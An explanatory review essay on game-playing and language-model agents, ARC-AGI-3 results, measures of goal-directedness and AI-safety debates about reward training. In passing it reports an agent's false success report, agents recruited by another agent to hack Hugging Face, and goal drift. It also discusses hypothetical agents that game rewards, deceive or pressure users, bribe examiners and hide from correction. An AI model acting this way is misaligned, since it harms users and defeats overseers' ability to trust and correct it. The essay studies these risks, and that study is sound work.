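The agents kept what they learned in shared notes and reusable code. Nineteen minutes into the run, one of them warned the others about a problem with Mineflayer's crafting command, and a function that fixed it later appeared in 655 programs written by all four agents. They also corrected false reports. One of auratian's programs reported a success that had not happened, and auratian withdrew the claim two minutes later. A fifth agent watched for cheating throughout the run and reported none.

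Several conditions made the task easier:

- Mineflayer told the agents exactly which blocks and creatures were around them, including blocks hidden behind rock, and gave them access to the dragon's internal state. A plugin planned their walking routes.
- The game was on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger cannot kill.
- The model already knew a great deal about both Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training data.

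Faldor and colleagues also describe only one run, the first they tried, so the result is weak evidence of how often such a team would succeed. The world server restarted six times, and 22% of the programs ended in an error.

Two hobby projects had already reported killing the dragon with AI. One, in September 2026, used a single agent running Claude Opus 5 with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, on Normal difficulty. The other combined a planning model with a model that selected actions, and played on Peaceful difficulty in a fixed world known to suit fast play. DeepMind's agents had a randomly generated world and no tools written for them beyond the standard library. The run is good evidence that a language model can pursue one goal through thousands of steps and recover from repeated failure, but, as Faldor and colleagues acknowledge, it does not test whether a model can learn an unfamiliar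 game.

### Can language models play games they have never seen?

Early in 2026, Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues predicted "almost certain failure" when a language model is given a new game. Popular Science quoted their paper in *Humans can still beat AI at video games*.

Togelius and his colleagues first argue that earlier successes were narrow. A system can be superhuman at one game and fail after a small change to the game's design. People learn new games quickly, partly because commercial games are built around the intuition and common sense that players acquire from years of dealing with real objects. Togelius and his colleagues report that one curiosity-driven reinforcement learning system took about 37 hours of continuous play to finish a game, while a typical person can work out even completely new mechanics in less than ten hours.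 The comparison is loose, since finishing a game is different from understanding its mechanics.

They propose a test in which one system would have to win each of the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store. It could not train on any of them beforehand and would get about as much playing time as a person needs. They say AI research is "nowhere near" passing it.

Togelius had experimental evidence for his doubts. He helped develop the benchmark presented in *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which uses a simple game-description language to create new arcade games and levels, so that models cannot rely on having seen them. He told NYU Tandon in *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* that all the language models he tested on an updated game benchmark failed. He was more positive about SIMA 2, and in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents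 inside Goat Simulator 3* he described real-time play from images alone as "hard mode".

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, tests a large part of the argument. It has 135 small turn-based game environments with no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to discover the rules and what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved every environment, while the leading language models all scored below 1%.

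The score measures efficiency as well as success. If the reference human needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the AI system needs $a$, the system's score for that level is

$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

The reference human is the second best of ten first-time players. A system that takes 20 actions where this person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Only actions that change the game count, so thinking longer between moves does not lower a model's score. Later levels carry more weight.

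Scores rose very quickly in the second half of 2026. The table compares each model's score in the standard test setup with its best reported result.

| Model | Released or tested | Standard setup | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
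| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The best recent scores come from the results page of ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark. The latest standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The gap between the columns comes mostly from how the setups handle memory. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The alternative setup preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI used the alternative setup to obtain the 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts such settings if every customer can use them and nobody designed them for the benchmark. He rejects software that contains knowledge of the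 test.

Software written for one game may be useless in the next. In an early experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known environment with the help of hand-written software and 0% on an unfamiliar one. More general tools can still help a lot. The research group Tufa Labs won an interim prize with a small open model that treats each game as a programming problem and writes Python to investigate it (ARC Prize, 2026). The group later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%.

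ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The model wrote down the rules of each unfamiliar game as short logical statements and invented its own shorthand to track the situation and plan its moves. In effect, it built a written world model as it played. MuZero needed billions of frames of practice to learn its model of an Atari game, and it stored that model in network weights, which are much harder to read than text.

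Togelius and his colleagues' prediction of almost certain failure was accurate for ARC-AGI-3 in March but wrong by September. It is still uncertain how far the new skill extends beyond games of this type. Claude Opus 5 was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained it on similar puzzles, though the company has not explained the improvement. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in an unusual way. Stronger models have since replaced Opus 5, so its results on Witness may not apply to them.

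ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out much of what makes commercial games hard. Its games are turn-based, while many games on Steam require quick reactions to detailed moving images and take many hours to finish. SIMA 2 plays in real time but completes only some tasks in unfamiliar games, and the Minecraft team finished a long game it already knew about. Neither result meets the conditions of the 100-game test.

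### Whether game training improves reasoning elsewhere

If practising games improved a language model's general reasoning, game training could also make it more capable outside games. SIMA 2's developers tested for this effect directly by giving the same tests to the original Gemini model, the model after imitation, and the model after both imitation and reinforcement learning. The table shows the change from the original model's score.

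| Test | After imitation | After imitation and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

These are relative changes. If the original model solved 60 of 100 mathematics problems, the imitation-trained model would solve about 45 and the final model about 51. The reinforcement learning stage alone raised the mathematics score by about 14%, but lowered the programming score by about 5% and the science score by about 4%.

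The SIMA Team describe the overall losses as modest and conclude that skill in virtual worlds need not come at the expense of general intelligence. That is fair compared with earlier systems, some of which lost the ability to hold a conversation after training only on actions. But a 15% drop in mathematics is a real loss, and SIMA 2 shows no sign of a general benefit. One training run cannot show whether rewards for playing games caused the partial recovery in mathematics. Most of SIMA 2's tasks reward moving around and handling objects. A text-based strategy game might exercise reasoning more directly, so these results do not rule out a benefit from other kinds of game.

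*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on six popular games, with optional software to help with perception, memory and reasoning. Across 13 models, scores on individual games were related to particular abilities outside games. This doesn't show whether practising games improves those abilities, because a model with better general training would probably do well at both, even if it had never practised a game.

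There is better evidence that general training helps with games. Gemini's knowledge of the world let SIMA 2 attempt Minecraft tasks that SIMA 1 had failed, and a coding agent not designed for Minecraft finished the game by writing programs.

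## What goal-directedness means and how it is measured

A system is goal-directed if the best way to predict its behaviour is to assume that it selects actions for their outcomes. Game agents seem to fit this description better than text predictors do. A game agent acts on its surroundings, and each action changes what it observes next. It often keeps trying after a failure, as the XLand agent did when it threw objects around until one landed as a ramp. Training by reward also favours whatever behaviour led to good outcomes.

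A text predictor does not influence the text it learns from, whereas an agent's actions affect what it observes next. This difference weakens once the predictor starts to write, because its own words become part of its input. A language agent also writes programs that change the world it acts in. Whether a system is an agent is therefore partly a matter of degree.

### Four characteristics of agency

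Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, identify four characteristics that tend to make a system more of an agent, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a person stepping in.
- **Goal-directedness:** it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
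- **Long-term planning:** it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

Chan and colleagues use a literature review as an example. A person using a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers and write the text, while a more agentic system would need only the topic. A factory robot may run for a long time without an operator, but they do not count it as an agent because it affects only the product it is making. They also distinguish agency from consciousness and moral responsibility, and say that moral responsibility stays with people.

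Goal-directedness is hard to judge from results alone, since a system can produce a useful outcome by accident. Researchers have proposed several ways to distinguish such accidents from goal-directed behavior.

### Testing whether behaviour would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a rock that happens to fit a pipe can block the water very well, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

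They illustrate it with a mouse on three icy squares in a row. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. It moves the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

Choosing left gives it a chance of 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, the two chances swap and left becomes the better choice. A mouse that learns about the change and switches to left is an agent by this definition, but a clockwork mouse that always goes right is not, even though it did equally well on the original ice.

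This definition matters for game agents because most policies have fixed weights after training and would keep their old behaviour if their actions began to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues therefore do not generally count a trained policy as an agent, but they do count the policy together with its training process. They treat thermostats the same way, because an existing thermostat would not adapt if the heater started cooling the room, but designers who knew about the change would have built it differently.

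This supports part of the contrast between reward and imitation, since only training by reward would adapt if someone swapped the coin and the chest. But some systems can adapt without changing their weights. AdA, the later XLand agent, discovers a task's hidden rules during play, and a language agent can read an error message and rewrite its program. On their own, without the training process, these systems come closer to meeting the definition than an ordinary game policy does.

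### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score. The paper starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior.

The method begins with a possible goal, written as a utility function $U$ that gives a number to each outcome. It then models a player who pursues that goal with an adjustable level of competence, $\beta$. For a single decision, the model's probability of choosing action $d$ in situation $s$ is

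$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]\right)}{\sum_{d'} \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]\right)}$$

When $\beta$ is 0, the modelled player acts at random. As $\beta$ rises, it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses the value of $\beta$ that best predicts the real policy $\pi$ and compares the prediction with a random guess among the $n$ available actions:

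$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

MacDermott and colleagues also use a mouse, this time without ice. It can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The model matches the mouse when

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}} = 0.8, \qquad \text{so } \beta = \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

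With natural logarithms, the score is

$$0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 - \log 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

The same calculation for other mice gives the following scores:

| Chance of moving towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high for goal-directedness as one that always reaches it, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position. The score adds up over all the decisions in a task, so tasks with more decisions allow higher scores.

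The score also depends on how hard the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies in a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge and wind that sometimes blew the agent off course. The best policy for reaching a single goal square scored 37.8. When three squares counted as the goal, the best policy scored only 16.8, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The researchers then used a program to find the utility function that best predicted the same policy, and the score rose to 33.6. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the one in the reward described its behavior better.

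MEG is zero for any outcome that a system cannot affect. A text predictor in training therefore has no goal-directedness towards the contents of the document it is predicting, although it could still score highly for the goal of predicting accurately.

The choice of what to measure can also make a score meaningless. Any policy that always acts the same way in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little. The score would show that a chatbot was steering its users' opinions only if researchers measured those opinions. A score obtained in familiar conditions may also not hold in new ones.

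### Fixed goals and goals from the context

A MuZero network trained on chess has one goal, winning at chess. An XLand agent pursues whichever goal appears in its input and changes course when someone replaces that goal. It would look unfocused if it were measured over many episodes against one goal, such as holding a purple sphere. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring this kind of agent requires including the instruction it received.

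Systems with fixed goals and systems that take their goals from context are dangerous in different ways. A system with a fixed goal keeps pursuing it whatever its users ask for, so correcting it means changing the system itself. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* warns that systems which pursue preferred states across contexts can become hard to predict and govern. When the context supplies the goal, the danger depends more on who controls the context. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, after another AI agent gave them that goal.

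AI safety writers disagree about whether very capable systems will end up with fixed goals. Jeremy Gillen argues in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, that a system can overcome new obstacles only if it chooses actions for their intended results. He once thought danger grew with the amount of reinforcement learning, but he now thinks any system capable enough to do research must be goal-directed to some extent, however it was trained.

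In the discussion that followed, one participant agreed that a highly capable system must be able to pursue goals but denied that it must have the same goal in every context. Another replied that changeable goals are unstable, giving the example of someone who ignores free money every Tuesday, regrets it on Wednesday and tries to change. They argued that a system doing long research projects would face similar pressure to make its goals consistent.

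The Tuesday argument assumes that the system remembers its earlier choices and can respond to them. This is not very plausible for a language agent that starts each task with an empty memory, but it is more plausible for one that keeps notes over a long project.

In experiments, language agents can also drift away from a goal given in their context. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of this "goal drift", gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones, in some cases over more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents tended to drift more in long tasks and under pressure to abandon their goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), newer agents had to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits in a trading simulation. They resisted direct pressure well, but when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too.

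Drift is a risk because someone could push an agent into harmful actions. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that resistance to drift is also a risk, because an agent that holds firmly to a goal could carry out a long deception. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that scores whether a system keeps a stable goal when its instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it.

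### How goal-directed language models are

A system may fail at a task because it lacks ability or because it does not use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure only the second kind of failure. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

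$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{best result with the model's own abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random choices would produce a 15 cm tower on average, the model's abilities would allow 17 cm, and it builds one of 16 cm. It scores 0.5 because its tower is halfway between the two. By this measure, the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time could be fully goal-directed if its eyesight kept it from doing better.

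The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three to five simulated blocks:

- **Information gathering:** build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement contains a random error.
- **Cognitive effort:** divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible.
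- **Plan and execute:** build those two towers, although 20% of actions go wrong at random and irrelevant text sometimes appears.
- **Combined:** do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

To estimate each model's abilities, the researchers tested the parts of each task separately. For example, they asked a model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated which tower it would build if its estimates were equally accurate during the full task.

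Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but then built a poor tower from those single measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score reflects a stable property of each model. In a test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, telling the model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

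The test measures only how an agent pursues the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give short answers may stop measuring early because of that training, so a low score does not mean it has no goals. Everitt and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's responses. Their results describe models from early 2025, and agents have since become much more persistent. *Math for AI safety* reports that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle had reached about sixteen hours by May 2026. But this figure measures performance, not how much of its ability an agent uses.

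A model can also fail because it has misunderstood its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues investigated this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, find its way through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, which it could see in full as text. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance.

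When a locked door blocked the route, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt.

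They also trained probes to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The probes identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the model and its goal close to their true positions, but often missed walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many apparent failures of goal-directedness may therefore have been sensible moves based on a wrong map, although with only four possible moves, some would match by chance.

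The evidence that the model used this map is weaker than the evidence that Sokoban networks use their plans. Altering a Sokoban network's plan reliably changed its route, but Arghal and colleagues could change GPT-OSS-20B's choices only by altering all its layers at once.

### Comparing the systems

The table rates six kinds of system on Chan and colleagues' four characteristics and lists the source of each system's goal. The ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement. MuZero and the XLand agents rate highly for goal-directedness, but they act only in games and simulations. Language agents pursue a goal persistently and have direct access to the outside world.

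| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning | Source of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero-type agent | High: finds its own strategy from rewards | Low: acts without help, but only in a game | High: its search picks moves for their predicted reward | High: its search compares sequences of moves | Fixed: the reward of one game |
| XLand agent | High: finds ways to reach unfamiliar goals | Low: acts without help, but only in a simulation | High: can stop when it reaches its goal, without seeing its reward | Medium: can rearrange objects to fit a goal, but fails when it needs several ramps | Context: a formula in its input |
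| Gato | Low: relies on demonstrations of each task | Medium: mostly plays games, but also controls a real robot | Medium: copies goal-seeking experts, but gets no reward for results | Low: has a short memory and no clear evidence of planning | Context: a demonstration in its prompt |
| SIMA 2 | High: turns a short instruction into many actions | Low: acts only in virtual worlds | High: its training rewards completing the user's task | Medium: reasons in text, but struggles with long tasks | Context: a user's instruction |
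| Text predictor | Medium: can write a solution without a set method | Low: a person decides what to do with the text | Low: its training ignores the effects of its text | Low: its training scores one token at a time | Context: any goal that the text implies |
| Language agent | High: can choose its own methods, as in Minecraft | High: can run code and use online services | High: persists after failure, though it can drift | High: a team pursued one goal for 27 hours | Context: a prompt or another agent's message |

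## Why training by reward is thought riskier than text prediction

In 2021, two AI safety writers argued that the dangerous AI systems would develop from game-playing agents rather than text predictors. At the time, the best game-playing agents could only try to win games, while OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known text predictor, could write about almost anything but did not pursue goals of its own.

### Two forecasts from 2021

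Daniel Kokotajlo made his case when DeepMind announced XLand in July 2021. He considered GPT-3 a general AI, though far below human level. He did not consider it an agent, because it did not behave in a goal-directed way. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was an agent but a narrow one. The XLand agents looked to him like the first sign of general agents, even if very poor ones.

He compared them to GPT-1, the small forerunner of GPT-3. He thought two more papers and a few orders of magnitude more computing power would produce the equivalent of GPT-3 for agents. The XLand network could still be made much larger. A reader estimated that it had 3.5 million parameters, and Kokotajlo pointed out that a fruit fly has more synapses than that.

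DeepMind's next XLand agent, AdA, had about 75 times as many parameters as its predecessor and could work out hidden rules, but it still acted only in XLand. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who helped build AlphaGo and MuZero, and the textbook author Richard Sutton acknowledge that agents of this type never moved from simulations to open-ended real-world problems. Researchers largely dropped the approach in favour of language models. Kokotajlo was right to expect general agents, but he was wrong about where they would come from. Developers mostly made them by giving language models tools and training them further by reward.

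In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expected a general AI to look more like MuZero than GPT-3. He argued that AlphaZero and MuZero improve with more computing power and GPT-3 does not. He was answering a participant's claim that no amount of computing power would make GPT dangerous, in an online question session published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*.

If Yudkowsky meant that larger text predictors would not be much better, he was wrong, since GPT-3's larger successors improved greatly. But he had said earlier in the session that simple systems were improving surprisingly fast with more computing power, so he may have meant something narrower. MuZero can search for longer when a move is hard, while GPT-3 spent the same amount of computation on every token. This was a real difference in 2021, but language models have since closed much of the gap by writing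 out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers use reward to train this reasoning. The general systems of 2026 therefore resemble MuZero in the respect he emphasised, although they started as text predictors.

Yudkowsky worried about such systems because a program that predicts consequences and searches through them can invent a harmful strategy nobody rewarded. For example, it might manipulate people simply because it predicts that this would work. The participant answered that this depends on the goals the designers choose, and that the designers would notice such a fault early. Yudkowsky expected that corrections made while a system was weak would fail once it became much more capable.

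This argument is about planning more than reward. The two are easy to confuse because MuZero both learns from reward and plans by searching, but a language agent can compare plans in writing whether or not its developers trained it with reward.

### How much freedom the training leaves

The argument against reward itself is about how well developers can foresee what they will get. It has four steps:

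1. Imitation and text prediction penalise a network for departing from recorded behaviour. In familiar situations, a well-trained network therefore acts roughly as the people in its data did.
2. Reinforcement learning scores results, so it strengthens any behaviour that the learner tries and that earns reward, including behaviour nobody had thought of.
3. In a rich environment, many different behaviours earn reward, and some of them, such as deceiving the person who gives it, are harmful.
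4. Developers are therefore less able to predict what a reward-trained system will do, and this matters more as the system becomes more capable and acts outside games.

The second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, which AlphaGo won, shows the first two steps. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recalls that commentators almost unanimously said no human would have played the program's 37th move. DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, and a network that had learned to match human play perfectly would play it just as rarely. But the only reward in Go is for winning, so a learner trained by reward that tried the move and won would become more likely to play it again.

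A surprising move in Go is harmless because the rules limit what a move can do. The pseudonymous writer porby illustrated the wider problem of surprising behaviour with a simulated two-legged robot that has to climb a mountain 15 kilometres away. A sparse reward comes only when the robot reaches the top, while a dense reward gives it feedback at every step, down to the position of each toe, and so leaves it little choice about how to move. If training with the sparse reward somehow succeeded, the robot might exploit an error in the simulated physics to fling itself across the map instead of walking.

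A little counting shows how fast this freedom grows. On a grid of 10 by 10 squares, the shortest route from one corner to the opposite one takes nine moves right and nine moves up, in any order. The number of such routes is

$$\binom{18}{9} = 48{,}620$$

A reward for arriving in 18 moves is the same for every 18-move route, including any that cross a flower bed. A recording of one careful walker shows a single route that avoids the flowers, even if nobody thought to mention them.

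Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of reinforcement learning agents, defines reinforcement learning by three features. Some outputs are better than others, nobody knows, even afterwards, what the ideal output would have been, and the system therefore has to explore, trying things out and repeating what works. Text prediction does not fit this definition, because the document always contains the right next token and the network does not need to explore.

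Byrnes thinks this is why reward-trained systems are harder to predict. A text predictor given the start of an ordinary web page will probably continue it in the style of a web page. But someone who knows everything about AlphaZero's training still has almost no idea what move it will make in a complicated position. Byrnes concluded only that AI built this way would need its own safety methods, not that it must end in disaster.

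### Three replies

porby's own view was less alarming than the mountain example suggests, because a sparse reward on its own rarely trains anything. Suppose a reward requires 40 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and the learner finds out only at the end whether it has succeeded. A learner that chooses at random succeeds once in $2^{40}$ attempts, or about 1.1 trillion. Even at IMPALA's 250,000 frames a second, with one choice per frame, the first reward would take more than five years on average. If each correct choice earned its own reward, the learner would get useful feedback from the start.

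Reinforcement learning that works in practice therefore relies on a lot of guidance. XLand's filter selected tasks that the agent could sometimes solve, and MuZero's model and search direct it towards promising moves. porby argued that this guidance also limits what the agent can become. MuZero can discover new chess strategies, but the structure of the game gives it no path to becoming a general intelligence with plans for the world outside it.

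Byrnes accepted this for MuZero but not for a future agent that could learn about any part of the world, including itself. He also argued that a method can be guided enough to work and still surprise people, as MuZero already does at chess. His larger example was human civilisation, since nobody could have predicted from the structure of the brain that people would one day build nuclear weapons. porby largely agreed, and said that methods like MuZero's, if used in a fully general environment, would be more worrying than the light reward training that chatbots received at the time.

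By the end of the exchange, the two were close to agreeing that how much room a method leaves for search matters more than what it is called. The name is a poor guide because the methods can be converted into one another. A developer can reward a network for predicting the next token correctly, which is technically reinforcement learning but leaves no more freedom than ordinary text prediction. A developer can also train an agent by reward and then train a second network to imitate it. The second network has never received a reward, but there is little reason to think it safer, because it copies whatever the first one discovered. Much of Gato's training data, for example, came from experts trained by reward. Learning from a fixed set of recordings, as the Multi-Game Decision Transformer did, also restricts the search.

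Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, objected that a developer who avoids training by reward may need a much smarter model to do the same work, and he thinks much of the danger comes from how smart a model is. He also argued that useful work requires some of what reward teaches, however the model learns it, including the ability to act competently and some awareness of what it can and cannot do.

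SIMA 2 is a loose example, since the small model it is built on did far better after game training than the larger Gemini Pro did without any. But that training included imitation as well as reward, so the comparison cannot show how much larger a model would have to be to make up for losing only the reward training. Greenblatt's argument also assumes that general intelligence is dangerous even in a system with little practice at pursuing goals. Someone who thinks the danger comes from agency might still prefer a smarter model that only answers questions. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn about agents that plan, act and pursue goals across almost all human tasks, and ask whether a non-agentic "Scientist AI" could be safer.

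Greenblatt suggested avoiding particular uses of reward, not all of them. He was most concerned about training that produces effective strategies people don't understand and training that rewards results a model can often get by cheating. He was less worried about training in which a person reviews everything the model did and judges whether it was sensible. He thought companies might even do too little of this kind of training, because careful human review takes more effort than making a model bigger.

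### The Era of Experience

Silver and Sutton want much more of the training that Greenblatt would restrict. They argue that imitation can bring an AI system to roughly human competence but probably not far beyond it in fields such as mathematics and science, because human data doesn't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. Relying on human judgement also limits an agent, because if an expert scores a plan before anyone carries it out, the agent can't learn a strategy that the expert undervalues.

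The agents they envisage would learn over months or years from one continuous stream of experience, and would act through computers, instruments and robots as well as conversation. They would learn to predict the effects of their actions and use those predictions to plan. Their rewards would be "grounded", meaning based on measured consequences. For example, a grounded reward for a cake recipe would come from a report by someone who had eaten the cake, rather than from a cook's opinion of the recipe.

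Silver and Sutton see early signs of the change in AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems. It started with about a hundred thousand human-made formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking program. They also count reasoning language models trained by reward as a step in this direction, so their proposal contrasts game players with language models less sharply than the 2021 forecasts did.

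They acknowledge that an agent acting alone for long periods gives people fewer chances to intervene, and that an agent with non-human ways of thinking may be harder to understand. They also recognise that an agent pursuing one measured quantity would not be a reliable servant. Their solution is a reward that adapts to the user. A neural network would combine signals from the world into a reward that suits the user's request, and the user's satisfaction would adjust the combination over time. A simplified version gives each signal $x_i$ a weight $w_i$ and has two levels:

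$$r_w = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad \pi_w = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{w,t}\right], \qquad w^* = \arg\max_w \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[F]$$

At the lower level, the agent learns the policy $\pi_w$ that earns the most reward under the current weights. At the upper level, the system searches for the weights that lead to the best feedback $F$ from the user.

Suppose an agent is helping a user get fit, and its reward is 1 point for every thousand steps the user takes. A plan that keeps the user walking half the night gives 20,000 steps and 4 hours of sleep, for a reward of 20. A moderate plan gives 10,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep, for a reward of 10, so the agent pushes the harsh plan. The tired user complains, and the system adds 3 points for each hour of sleep. The harsh plan now scores 20 + 12 = 32 and the moderate plan 10 + 24 = 34, so the agent recommends the moderate plan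 instead.

Silver and Sutton apply the same reasoning to the thought experiment of an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips, arguing that signs of human concern would change the reward long before that happened. They compare this to the way people revise the targets they set each other when someone starts gaming those targets, and admit that it does not guarantee perfect alignment. They also expect that an agent that keeps learning can adapt when its surroundings change, for example when a machine breaks or a pandemic starts. Finally, they note that real experiments, such as drug trials, take time, which may slow any rapid self-improvement.

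### Byrnes's objection

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that the most powerful future AI will probably learn from experience, but he rejects the safety proposal because he thinks every reward it could produce would lead a capable enough agent to behave badly. In the fitness example, the agent could strap the user's step counter to a paint shaker. If the counter recorded 100,000 steps while the user slept for 8 hours, the reward would be 100 + 24 = 124, far more than either honest plan would earn. Adding more signals gives the upper level more combinations to choose from, but Byrnes sees no reason to think any of them is safe.

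In his view, including the user's feedback in the reward does not solve the problem, because an agent might pressure or deceive the user into giving good feedback. An agent asked to teach someone Spanish over five years might collect money by any available means to pay for tutors, or it might bribe the examiner. A reward that covered only the next hour would make such schemes less attractive, but the agent would also lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

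The user could notice the paint shaker and correct the reward again. Byrnes agrees that this is how researchers fix reinforcement learning systems today. They train an agent, watch what it does, and change the reward or the environment if they don't like the result. He expects this to keep working, and making money, for quite a while, but to fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat the correction as an obstacle and hide what it is doing. One reader suggested that developers might have to stop agents from gaming rewards anyway before they could build extremely capable ones. Byrnes replied that developers could correct lying and cheating in the reasoning models of 2025 by ordinary means, but that he was concerned with later systems in which reward played a much larger part.

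Byrnes also distinguishes these agents from language models by how they learn from people. In text prediction, the network learns to reproduce the behaviour it observes, so if people in the training text respond kindly to bad news, it learns to produce kind responses. A reinforcement learning agent that watches people learns only facts about them. If it sees someone queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but it has no reason to queue unless it already wants some. Similarly, it could learn exactly how kind people behave without wanting to be kind. Most people want to be kind because of innate social drives, which Byrnes believes come from the brain's own reward system through a mechanism nobody yet understands.

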